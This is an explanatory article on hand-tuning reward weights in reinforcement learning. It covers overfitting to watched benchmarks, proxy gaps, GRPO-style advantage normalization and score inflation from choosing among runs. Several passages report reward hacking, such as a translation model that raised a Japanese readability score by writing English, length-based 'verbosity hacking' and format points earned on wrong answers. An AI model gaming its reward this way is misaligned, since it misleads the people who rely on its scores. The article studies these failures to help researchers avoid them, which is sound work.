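# Tuning Reward Weights by Hand Against Evaluations: Overfitting, Gaming and the Alternatives

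## What does tuning reward weights against an evaluation involve?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. Over thousands of attempts, a scoring rule turns each outcome into a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The program's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. In a robot, the policy maps sensor readings to motor commands. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, and its action is the text it writes in response to a prompt.

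People rarely want only one thing from a policy. Someone training a model to solve mathematics problems wants right answers, but also answers short enough to read and laid out so that a script can find the result. The usual solution is to score each wish separately and add up the scores:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k$$

Each $r_i$ is a reward component, and each $w_i$ is a scalarization weight that sets how much one unit of that component is worth relative to the others. Only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best, since multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the ranking of policies. The mathematics doesn't determine these ratios, so somebody has to choose them.

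### What people adjust

*Train Long, Think Short* (2025), a paper on getting models to reason in fewer words, uses this sum, with weights for correctness, length and formatting. *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, gives the numbers: 0.1 for the required format, a further 0.9 for a right answer, 0.1 for keeping to one language throughout, and a deduction of up to 0.1 as the response nears the length limit. A response that breaks the format gets zero and no further grading, so the formula contains a gate as well as weights. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs that failed, describes the reverse gate. A model was collecting format points while getting the problem wrong, and the fix was to reward format only when the answer was correct.

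When no program can check an answer, as with medical advice, developers write a rubric, which is a list of criteria worth points, and a second model judges which criteria the answer meets. HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, has criteria for each prompt, each worth a positive or negative whole number of points. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used the resulting score directly as the training reward. Rubric points are reward weights, except that every prompt has its own set.

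Shaping terms are different because designers add them only to speed up learning when the real reward comes too seldom to learn from. A car rewarded only on arrival will crash many times before it first arrives, so designers add small rewards for behaviour that looks like good driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers and found shaping in 13 of them, with rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, for overtaking, or for not changing lanes. Rewarding a car for not changing lanes also discourages it from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

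One kind of shaping is safe in a precise sense. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let the designer pick any function $\Phi$ that gives each state $s$ (each situation the agent can be in) a number called its potential, for instance minus the distance to the goal. On every move from $s$ to the next state $s'$ the agent then receives an extra

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

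where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is the number, at most 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Over a whole run these payments telescope. The agent collects each state's potential on arrival and pays it back on departure, and if the potential is zero at the end, all that remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. No policy can change where it starts. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other added reward can make a worse policy come out on top, unless one assumes something more about the environment.

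Ad hoc shaping has no such guarantee because its rewards need not cancel when the agent returns to where it started. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, describes a bicycle-riding agent built by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm that learned to ride in circles. Its shaping reward was positive for progress towards the goal and zero for riding away, so each lap produced a net gain in reward. With a potential and no discounting, the penalty for riding away would have cancelled the reward for riding towards the goal. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call ad hoc shaping typically unsafe, meaning that it is likely to change which policy is optimal.

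Nearly all the bonuses in language-model training can change which response is best, because they are not potential-based. A model usually gets its reward once, for the finished response, and a potential-based term would add the same constant to every response to a given prompt. A brevity bonus favours some responses over others, so it cannot be potential-based. It changes what counts as the best response, which is fine if brevity is part of the goal and a distortion if it is not.

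### The tuning loop

Nobody can work out in advance what behaviour a given set of weights will produce, so people find out by training. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe the routine: assign the weights, train, look at the resulting policy, and re-engineer the reward until the behaviour is acceptable. They call this "a semi-blind manual process", since the designer sees only the results of the settings tried and may miss a much better one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the same steps and gives the process's nickname, "graduate student descent", a joke on gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The benchmark or test suite that people look at between rounds is the watched evaluation.

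In an invented example, a team trains a model on a large set of mathematics problems and evaluates it on a separate test of 200. The reward scores correctness and format as 0 or 1, and brevity on a scale from 1 for a short response to 0 for a long one. The weight on correctness stays at 1. Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

| Round | Brevity weight | Format weight | Right out of 200 | Average length |
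|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 116 (58%) | 700 tokens |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 132 (66%) | 2,600 tokens |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 138 (69%) | 2,500 tokens |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 141 (70.5%) | 3,100 tokens |

Round 1 produces a model that guesses. A long, careful response loses half a point of brevity reward, so it earns more reward on average only if the extra work raises the chance of a right answer by more than 50 percentage points. The team sees many short wrong answers and cuts the brevity weight to 0.1, which lowers that threshold to 10 points. They cut the format weight too, and the score jumps. Then someone reads the failures and finds eight correct answers that the grading script missed because the model had not put them in the box where the script looks. The team raises the format weight to 0.3, and the total rises by six. In round 4 the team halves the brevity weight on a hunch, gains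 three problems, and stops.

The model never trained on a test problem, but the 200 test problems still influenced its training, because the team used their scores to choose the final reward weights of 0.05 and 0.3. If the team had fixed four settings beforehand and kept the best, the test could have contributed at most two bits of information, enough to identify one run in four. Reading individual failures lets in more information. The team made the change after round 2 in response to eight particular problems and a quirk of one script.

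In real projects, more information passes from the evaluation into the reward than this. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that transcribes document pages and was trained with 34 reward components. For many of them, it lists the benchmark rule that the component mirrors. One component is the table metric of ParseBench, a public test of document transcription. Another finds formulas with a benchmark's own extraction code. The finished model scored highest on ParseBench among the nine systems compared. A score computed by much the same rules as the reward is weak evidence that the reward was a good one, though there is nothing improper in using those rules, and customers presumably want accurate tables.

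Mistral's team used benchmarks in a more ordinary way, to choose between training options. They tried rewarding code for the fraction of tests it passed, instead of only when it passed them all. Training discarded a third as much data, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was 2% lower, so they went back to the all-or-nothing reward. For the smaller of their two models, they also chose the starting checkpoint (a saved version of the model) by its score on AIME'24, a school mathematics competition. *Magistral* reports results on both benchmarks.

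Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of adjustment: tuning a shaping term that the designer has kept separate from the true reward, and correcting the reward when observed behaviour teaches the designer something about the task. By that standard, the team's first cut to the brevity weight is defensible, since they had discovered that they did not value brevity at half a correct answer. The round 4 change does not meet the standard because the team's only reason for it was the score.

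### Overtuning and the proxy gap

The loop can go wrong in two ways that look alike from inside, because in both of them the watched score goes up.

Overtuning means choosing a setting that scores better on the watched evaluation than one already tried, but worse on fresh data of the same kind. It happens because scores are noisy. A score of about 70% on 200 problems has a standard error of roughly 3.2 percentage points, so the 1.5 points gained in round 4 could easily be luck, and round 3 might well score higher on a new set of 200. Training adds more noise, since two runs with identical reward weights but different random seeds will not score the same. Small tests make this problem much worse. Verma ranked several models on 36 samples and saw the order change when the evaluation grew to 500. The standard error of a score near 50% is about 8 points with 36 samples and about 2 with 500. *LLMZero*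 (2026), which has language-model agents choose the training settings, reports a phase of training in which the validation score crept upwards while the score on a hidden test fell.

The proxy gap is the difference between what an evaluation measures, even with unlimited data, and what its users want. The invented test checks only the final answer, so a 3,000-token response loses no points for length, and tuning will push the brevity weight towards zero whether the test has 200 problems or two million. *How2Everything* (2026), which trains models to write step-by-step instructions, measured this effect. With a reward for staying near the reference length, a small model scored 43.5 on the project's benchmark and averaged 98 tokens per answer. Without that reward, it scored 54.4 and averaged 130. A larger model's score rose from 48.6 to 67.0 as its answers grew by half. *How2Everything* calls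 this verbosity hacking and keeps the length reward. A team tuning only for the benchmark would have removed it, because the small model scored about 11 points higher without it.

A proxy gap can exist without any tuning. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports two hand-scripted policies that hop facing backwards or rock in place, yet score about as well as the best trained policies on the walking and crawling tasks. Tuning only makes it more likely that someone ends up with such a policy.

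Overtuning and proxy gaps need different remedies. Fresh problems expose overtuning, but if the same script grades them, it will still reward long responses. Closing a proxy gap takes a different measurement, or someone willing to overrule the current one. The Chinese company DeepSeek overruled its own tests in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), keeping a reward for writing in a single language despite a slight loss of performance, because people find the output easier to read. Some changes are hard to classify. Round 3 of the invented example was an improvement if users also rely on the box, but otherwise it only accommodated the grading script.

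### How common the practice is

Two studies counted how often people tune rewards by trial and error in classical reinforcement learning. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on driving and learned through correspondence how the reward was designed in eight of them. In all eight cases, the researchers wrote a linear reward function and then adjusted its weights or components by trial and error until the policy was satisfactory. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, of whom 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They also cite the driving result as covering all 19 papers, which overstates it because the other 11 are unaccounted for. Both samples are small and predate the wave of reinforcement learning on language models, but such near-unanimous agreement would be surprising if the practice were unusual.

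People can try many reward weights when each setting is quick to check. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Participants checked each setting against an expert's preferences over 15 pairs of video clips, without training a policy between attempts. They adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, or 44 times when the software also gave them a score for agreement with the expert. A language-model team has to train a model to see what a setting actually does, so it presumably tries far fewer.

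No comparable survey covers language models, and their technical reports vary in how much they disclose about reward weights. *DeepSeek-R1* weights accuracy and format equally without giving a reason. *Magistral* lists its weights but does not explain them. Rangapur and colleagues call their weights "hand-tuned" and do not publish them. Knox and colleagues suspect trial and error whenever a paper presents a reward without explaining its design. For language models, a missing explanation is weaker evidence of trial and error, since someone who did no tuning would also pick equal weights.

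Other papers explain how they chose their weights. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), on answering questions in one language from documents in another, started with three weights of 1 and halved the one for language to stop it from dominating early training. *OASES* (2026), on training models to search for information, tested a range of weights for intermediate steps on a question-answering benchmark and found that 0.6 worked best for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.2 for one with 14 billion. Every positive value beat zero, so rewarding intermediate steps seems sound, but the best weight did not carry over to the larger model. *OpenJarvis* (2026), on AI assistants that run on personal devices, varies its four weights one at a time and defends the default as "a non-extreme point" rather than a tuned optimum. The stated purpose is to reduce the risk that its results reflect "implicit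 hyperparameter search", a search over settings that nobody reported as one.

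## What does changing a weight do to the trained model?

Tuning would take fewer rounds if people could predict what a new weight will do. A weight sets the exchange rate between reward components, but how strongly each component drives training also depends on how much its scores vary from one response to the next. Weights of 1 and 0.5 therefore don't by themselves make one goal count twice as much as the other in training.

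### From rewards to advantages

Most of the language-model experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ responses, often between 4 and 16. Response $j$ receives a total reward $R_j$, the weighted sum of its components, and GRPO converts that total into an advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

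Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size.

Subtracting the mean removes whatever the responses have in common. If all of them follow the required format, the format reward adds the same amount to each total and drops out, whether its weight is 0.1 or 10. A reward's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. Suppose that, on some problem, 60% of a model's responses are right and 95% are correctly formatted. A score of 0 or 1 with pass rate $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives 0.49 for correctness and 0.22 for format. With the invented team's final weights of 1 and 0.3, the weighted spreads are 0.49 and 0.065, a ratio of 7.5 to 1, compared with 3.3 to 1 for the weights alone. Once 99% of responses are correctly formatted, the ratio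 is 16 to 1 with the same weights, which is one argument for methods that change the weights during training.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, turned this into a theorem. The advantage is only the total reward, shifted and rescaled, so a component's correlation with the advantage equals its correlation with the total. For a very large group that is

$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

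where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of component $i$ after weighting, $\sigma$ that of the total, and $X_i$ the sum of the component's covariances with all the others. If the components are uncorrelated, $X_i$ is zero and the expression reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$.

If two uncorrelated reward components each have a weight of 1, and their standard deviations are 1 and 5, the total has a variance of 26 and a standard deviation of about 5.10. The first component's correlation with the total is 1/5.10 ≈ 0.20, and the second's is 5/5.10 ≈ 0.98. The first accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the training signal. Raising the first weight to 5 or lowering the second to 0.2 would balance the components, and each would then have a correlation of about 0.71 with the total.

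GRPO does follow the weights. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that every response in a group has the same divisor, so the relative weights in the numerator are preserved. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that summing first and normalizing afterwards follows the weighted sum of raw rewards. If a point on one scale is worth a point on the other, the component with the bigger differences should dominate. But the units usually come from arbitrary choices in how the scorer was built, and few people have considered whether a tenth of a point on a readability formula is worth a tenth of a point on a translation metric.

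Large variation in a reward can also be noise. Ichihara and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 actions, each with a fixed hidden value, and gave the learner three rewards based on that value, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second to make the second harder to improve. GRPO improved slowly or not at all on the two less noisy rewards, although these were more informative. When each reward was rescaled to the same spread, the learner found a better policy sooner.

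### A readability score that took over

The same paper shows what this can do to a language model. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They added two rewards with equal weights: BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. With GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese. One output, a simplified English sentence about how technology has changed our lives, scored 0.99 for readability.

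On the test set, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A judge model not used in training preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. MO-GRPO fixes this by computing a separate advantage for each component, normalized by that component's own mean and standard deviation, and adding them up. This removed nearly all of the readability gain, most of which had been fake. Readability ended at 0.69 and BLEURT at 0.66, and the judge preferred the new translations 68.8% of the time.

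The results for Chinese were similar. The original Llama model failed to produce Chinese for 14.7% of the test sentences. Training with GRPO raised that failure rate to 68.7%, while training with MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%.

Two further experiments in the paper suggest that the choice of algorithm matters less than these figures imply. With a large penalty for non-Chinese output, GRPO's failures fell to 1.2% and its win rate with the judge rose to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO with the same penalty. In the Japanese task, Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and spread once, on older translation data, and kept those scales fixed. The reward hacking disappeared, and the results were only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. A pair of fixed weights based on such a measurement would therefore have prevented the failure. The researchers warn, however, that the statistics differ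 between kinds of text, so a scale measured on one kind can be wrong for another.

Equalizing conflicting reward components can leave the model almost unchanged. In a test of MO-GRPO on general instructions, one reward came from a preference model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other was a score for staying near a reference length. Training raised Llama's preference score only from 5.26 to 5.28 and left its length score at 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting goals, but a team that expected training to improve the model might disagree.

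### Normalizing each component separately

In *GDPO*, Nvidia researchers Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same separate normalization by another argument. They consider two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071, so GRPO's advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. If the better response earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation also doubles, so the advantages are the same. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding, so a response that beats the other on one reward gets +0.7071 and one that beats it on both gets +1.4142. It then rescales the sums across the whole training batch, which keeps that two-to-one difference.

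In GDPO the weights multiply components that already have the same spread, so each weight is closer to that component's share of the total, but it no longer sets the rate at which one raw reward trades against another. Olaleye and colleagues show that separate normalization in effect divides each weight by the component's standard deviation on that prompt, so a component that barely varies gets a large boost. In their tool-calling task, where a model has to write a correct call to a software function, the length reward for acceptable responses only ranged from 0.61 to about 0.76. When every response in a group was acceptable, GDPO scaled up those trivial differences until they had the same spread as any other component.

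This may be why comparisons of the two methods give such uneven results. Liu and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% tool-calling accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes and found that the methods scored within 0.2 points of each other at the three smaller sizes, while GDPO scored 1.6 points higher at the largest. Olaleye and colleagues found that, on problems held out from training, GRPO matched or slightly beat GDPO with two and four rewards but did worse with three. Separate normalization protects against badly mismatched scales, but the case for it is weak when the scales are already reasonable.

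Overlap between reward components also distorts the weights. A format reward that is given only for right answers rises and falls with correctness, so adding the two counts their common part twice. Olaleye and colleagues built a method that removes the double counting and tested it on school mathematics with weights of 1.0 for correctness and 0.3 for format. The two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, so the correction changed the effective weights to 2.94 and −2.01. The model learned to avoid the format, and its format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. For weights $a > b$, they prove that the correction makes the smaller one negative whenever the correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.55 here. GRPO and GDPO cannot reverse a sign like this, but the example shows that the weight applied in training can be far from the one in the configuration file.

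### A sweep of the length weight

If unequal spreads were the only problem, changing a weight under GDPO would have a predictable effect. Liu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using competition mathematics. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, with its weight fixed at 1. The other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens, and they trained the model with its weight set to 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Before training, 85.6% of the model's responses to AIME problems exceeded the limit. The table gives that share after training. In the two right-hand columns, only correct answers could earn the length reward.

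| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, correct answers only | GDPO, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With the plain length reward, cutting the weight by a quarter or a half hardly changed how often responses ran long, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 moved the share slightly the wrong way under both algorithms. Only at 0.25 did it clearly rise. Even then the model stayed within the limit at least 95% of the time. (Each figure stands alone, with no spread over random seeds, so the small reversals may be seed noise.)

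Liu and colleagues' explanation is that keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, so the model learns to get the length reward early, whatever its weight. By the arithmetic from round 1 of the invented example, a long response has a higher expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than the length weight $w$. The original model got 55.4% of AIME answers right while hardly limiting its length, and the trained models got between 50% and 55% right while almost always staying short. The comparison is rough, because training also improves a model's mathematics. But if extra length raises accuracy by about five percentage points on average, then 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 are all far above the weight at which the model would start writing more, and so is 0.25 on most problems.

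GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the weight matter even less on hard problems. Suppose all the responses in a group are wrong. Their total rewards then differ only through the length reward, so $w$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage and cancels. On that problem, a weight of 0.25 pushes the model towards short answers as strongly as a weight of 1.0.

The same cancellation would explain a surprising result in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026). The study trained models with GRPO and a brevity bonus of 0.3 for correct answers, then added a length penalty on wrong answers with a weight of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Every run with a penalty eventually collapsed, which the study defines as very short reasoning together with a lasting fall in accuracy of at least 5%. Even a weight of 0.01, which looks negligible in the reward formula because it is thirty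 times smaller than the bonus, was enough to cause collapse by step 800.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

The two right-hand columns come from a conditioned reward, which uses the same kind of gate that Verma put on format points. A short answer now earns $1 + w$ if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, so a long answer has the higher expected reward when its chance of being right exceeds $1 + w$ times that of a short one. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time with short answers, then without the gate a long answer would have to be right more than 110% of the time to do better at a weight of 1.0, which is impossible, and more than 35% of the time at 0.25. With the gate, those thresholds fall to 20% and 12.5%. When every response in a group is wrong, none gets a length reward, so nothing pushes the model towards brevity.

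With the gate, each cut in the weight raised the share of responses over the length limit under both algorithms. Under GRPO, the share rose in fairly even steps from 29.2% to 51.2%, and average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 68.3% to 70.6%. Under GDPO, the first cut, to 0.75, raised the share from 12.3% to 31.9%, but the next two together added less than a percentage point. The gate therefore made the direction of the change predictable, but not always its size. Adding the gate also had a much larger effect than any change of weight without it. Under GRPO, adding it at a weight of 1.0 raised the share of long responses by 27 percentage points, while cutting the ungated weight to 0.25 raised it by three.

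A gate does not guarantee stability, either. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* found it necessary to reward brevity only in correct answers, but some of its runs still degenerated by chance.

In other experiments, the weights worked only partly or broke the model. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to write process models (formal descriptions of a workflow) and weighted three dimensions of quality 3:1:1. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters collapsed into similar outputs that mostly violated the rules, whatever the input. A Qwen model moved partway in the intended direction, always with side effects on other qualities.

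### Fitting the weights to rankings

People who cannot guess good weights can sometimes compute them without any training runs. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) to train a chatbot when to refuse a request. They broke the desired behaviour into simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental", and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true of a response. These estimates, with a few summary grades built from them, gave about 20 features. The training reward was the score of an existing helpfulness model plus a weighted sum of the features.

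To find the weights, they generated four responses to each prompt, running from an ideal one to an unacceptable one, so that the correct ranking was known in advance. For every pair they computed

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R(\text{worse}) - R(\text{better})\bigr)$$

which is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Minimizing the average of this quantity took a couple of minutes on a laptop. They could also test the reward before using it, by counting how often it ranked a flawed response above the ideal one on prompts kept aside. With their largest grader, that happened in 0.3% to 1.5% of comparisons.

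For comparison, they set weights by hand, giving each response between 1 point (ideal) and −1 (disallowed content) according to its grade, and then tried the same weights multiplied by ten. These are the results for a medium-sized model. (Two column headings in the paper's appendix appear to have changed places, and the labels here follow its main text.)

| Weights | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
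|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

Multiplying the weights by ten changed the first two measures by less than three points each and the third by 65. The spread of the helpfulness score probably explains the difference. Under the smaller weights, disallowed content lowers the reward by two points compared with an ideal refusal, but a flaw in style lowers it by only two thirds of a point, which ordinary variation in helpfulness could easily outweigh.

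On the combined measure of safety and usefulness, the fitted weights scored 94.1, against 93.1 and 92.9 for the two hand-set versions, with standard errors just under 1, so fitting was not clearly better. The fitted weights refused fewer safe requests, while the hand-set ones let through less disallowed content, and someone still has to decide which matters more. Fitting also still involves a tuning loop. Mu and colleagues describe evaluating the combined reward and, if necessary, changing the features or the fitting procedure, but most rounds of this loop need no reinforcement learning. The results depend partly on the grader, since the same kind of grader supplied the reward and scored the finished models on new prompts.

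### Where a wide range of weights works

In the largest set of runs on this question, by contrast, some weights could be changed widely with little effect on success. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 policies to move a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. Their reward had a bonus for completing the task, a penalty for distance from the target and an optional penalty for muscular effort. In a task where the arm had to press the button matching a coloured signal, every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100% success rate when they left out the effort penalty. Larger bonuses only slowed learning, which took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100. Varying the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 made little difference to success.

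Pressing the button and keeping the finger close to it don't compete as goals, because a finger has to approach the button to press it. The policy that earns the bonus also keeps the distance small, so no ratio between the two weights makes a different policy much better. Minimizing effort does compete with these goals, because an arm that never moves uses none. With three of the four effort models, weights above 10 stopped the agent from completing the task. Performance was sensitive even to the bonus weight in a task that gave the bonus at every moment the finger stayed on a moving target. Weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well there, but 8 made the tracking worse.

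Language models can also be insensitive to changes in reward weights. *ProSR* (2026), which trains a model to reason about space in images, varied two shaping weights between 0.05 and 0.20, and the average benchmark score stayed between 68.5 and 69.3. But one of the paper's diagnostics of faulty reasoning ranged from 0.0017 to 0.0186 over the same settings, so a team that checked only the benchmark would have missed this difference.

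Tuning by trial and error makes sense when goals compete, because the reward formula doesn't make the effect of a weight change obvious. Someone might halve a length weight, see nothing happen, then halve it again and get longer answers. But much of the searching is avoidable. Sampling a few hundred groups of responses before training takes very little compute, and it shows the spread of every component and how often a component is the only one that varies. Selder and colleagues applied the rules they had learned from simple tasks to a new one, typing on a keyboard, and set the bonus weight to 30 because the bonus ended the attempt. Their first reward function brought the error rate below 10% in two million training steps, where earlier work had needed five million and a two-stage curriculum. A typical run of such an arm model takes 12 to 72 hours, so each round of guessing they could skip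 saved considerable time.

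## How much can choosing among runs inflate a score?

Suppose a team trains a model under 20 settings of the reward weights, tests every run on 500 problems and reports the best score. Suppose also that the weights make no difference, so every run has a true accuracy of 60%. The reported score will very likely be above 60%, because the team picked the run whose score was raised most by chance. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this the winner's curse and proposes a corrected estimate.

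### The best of 20 equal runs

A single score on 500 problems has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/500}$, or about 2.2 percentage points. Call this $\sigma$, and treat the error $X_i$ of each run as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. For $k$ runs and any positive number $t$,

$$e^{t\,E[\max X_i]} \;\le\; E\bigl[e^{t\max X_i}\bigr] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} E\bigl[e^{tX_i}\bigr] \;=\; k\,e^{\sigma^2t^2/2}$$

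The first step is Jensen's inequality (the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials), and the second replaces the largest term by the sum of all of them. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ bounds the expected maximum by $\ln k/t + \sigma^2 t/2$. This is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln k}/\sigma$, which gives

$$E[\max X_i] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives this proof in an appendix, and the proof does not require the errors to be independent. If they are independent, the formula grows at the right rate but is too high when $k$ is small. For 20 runs it gives 5.4 points, or 4.3 with a correction term from *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random walks. The exact value is 4.1, so the team should expect to report about 64% for a model that is right 60% of the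 time.

| Equal runs | Expected inflation, independent errors | Expected inflation, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 4.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 5.5 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 7.1 points | 5.0 points |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of runs. Going from 20 runs to 1,000 less than doubles it, while making the test four times as large would halve every figure in the table.

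If the runs are equally good, the only harm is an inflated score. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, point out that a gap between the watched score and true performance is necessary for overtuning but not sufficient. The team can end up with a worse setting when the settings differ in quality and noise hides the difference. If one of the 20 settings were truly two points better than the rest and the errors were independent, it would score highest only about one time in five.

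### Shared problems, sampled answers and random seeds

The 20 runs are normally scored on the same 500 problems. If many of those problems happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and this shared luck doesn't affect which run wins. If the errors of every pair of runs have correlation $\rho$, the inflation is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be with independent errors.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about equal to the variance of one model's score. If two scores have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2(1-\rho)$ times the variance of one score, so this finding implies a correlation of about 0.5. That correlation reduces the expected inflation for 20 runs from 4.1 points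 to 2.9.

The correlation isn't higher because a language model samples its answers at random, and two runs don't share that randomness even on identical problems. Wang found that when two models are compared on the same test, sampling answers usually adds more noise than the choice of problems does. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 software tasks, the noise from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth as large as the noise from sampling. A team comparing such similar runs can therefore remove most of the remaining noise by averaging the scores of several answers per problem.

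Image classifiers give one fixed answer per image, and their errors are correlated to about the same degree. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, examined 66 models on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their errors had been independent. On another benchmark, models from an automated search over network designs agreed in this sense on 97.5% of images, but they averaged 96.8% accuracy and would have agreed on about 94% by chance. Two models with equal accuracy $p$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors agree at a rate of $1 - 2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$, which gives a correlation of about 0.6 in both cases. At that value, choosing among 20 runs would inflate the score by 2.6 points.

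Seed noise pushes the winner's expected score back up, because two runs with identical weights don't end at the same true accuracy. Suppose random seeds move true accuracy by a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the test noise that differs between runs has a standard deviation of 1.55 points. The variances add, so the combined spread is $\sqrt{1.55^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.16$ points, and the winner's expected score rises to 64.0%. About half of this four-point lead is real, since the winning model has an expected true accuracy of about 62%, but that gain comes from the seed, not the weights. If the team trains again with the same weights and a new seed, it should expect 60%.

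### When each setting depends on earlier scores

So far the team has fixed its list of settings before seeing any scores. For such a list, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of one run's score missing its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, where $n$ is the number of test items. By the union bound, the chance that any of the $k$ runs misses by that much is at most $k$ times that bound. The error the team must allow for therefore grows only like $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$.

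In the tuning loop, people choose each setting after seeing the earlier scores. The seventh run therefore depends on the test, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it directly. One way to repair the argument is to apply the union bound to every run the team might have made. A score on $n$ items has $n+1$ possible values, so a team that follows a definite rule could see up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ different sequences of scores before round $k$, each with its own next run. The logarithm of the number of possible runs is then about $k \ln n$ instead of $\ln k$, and the possible error grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

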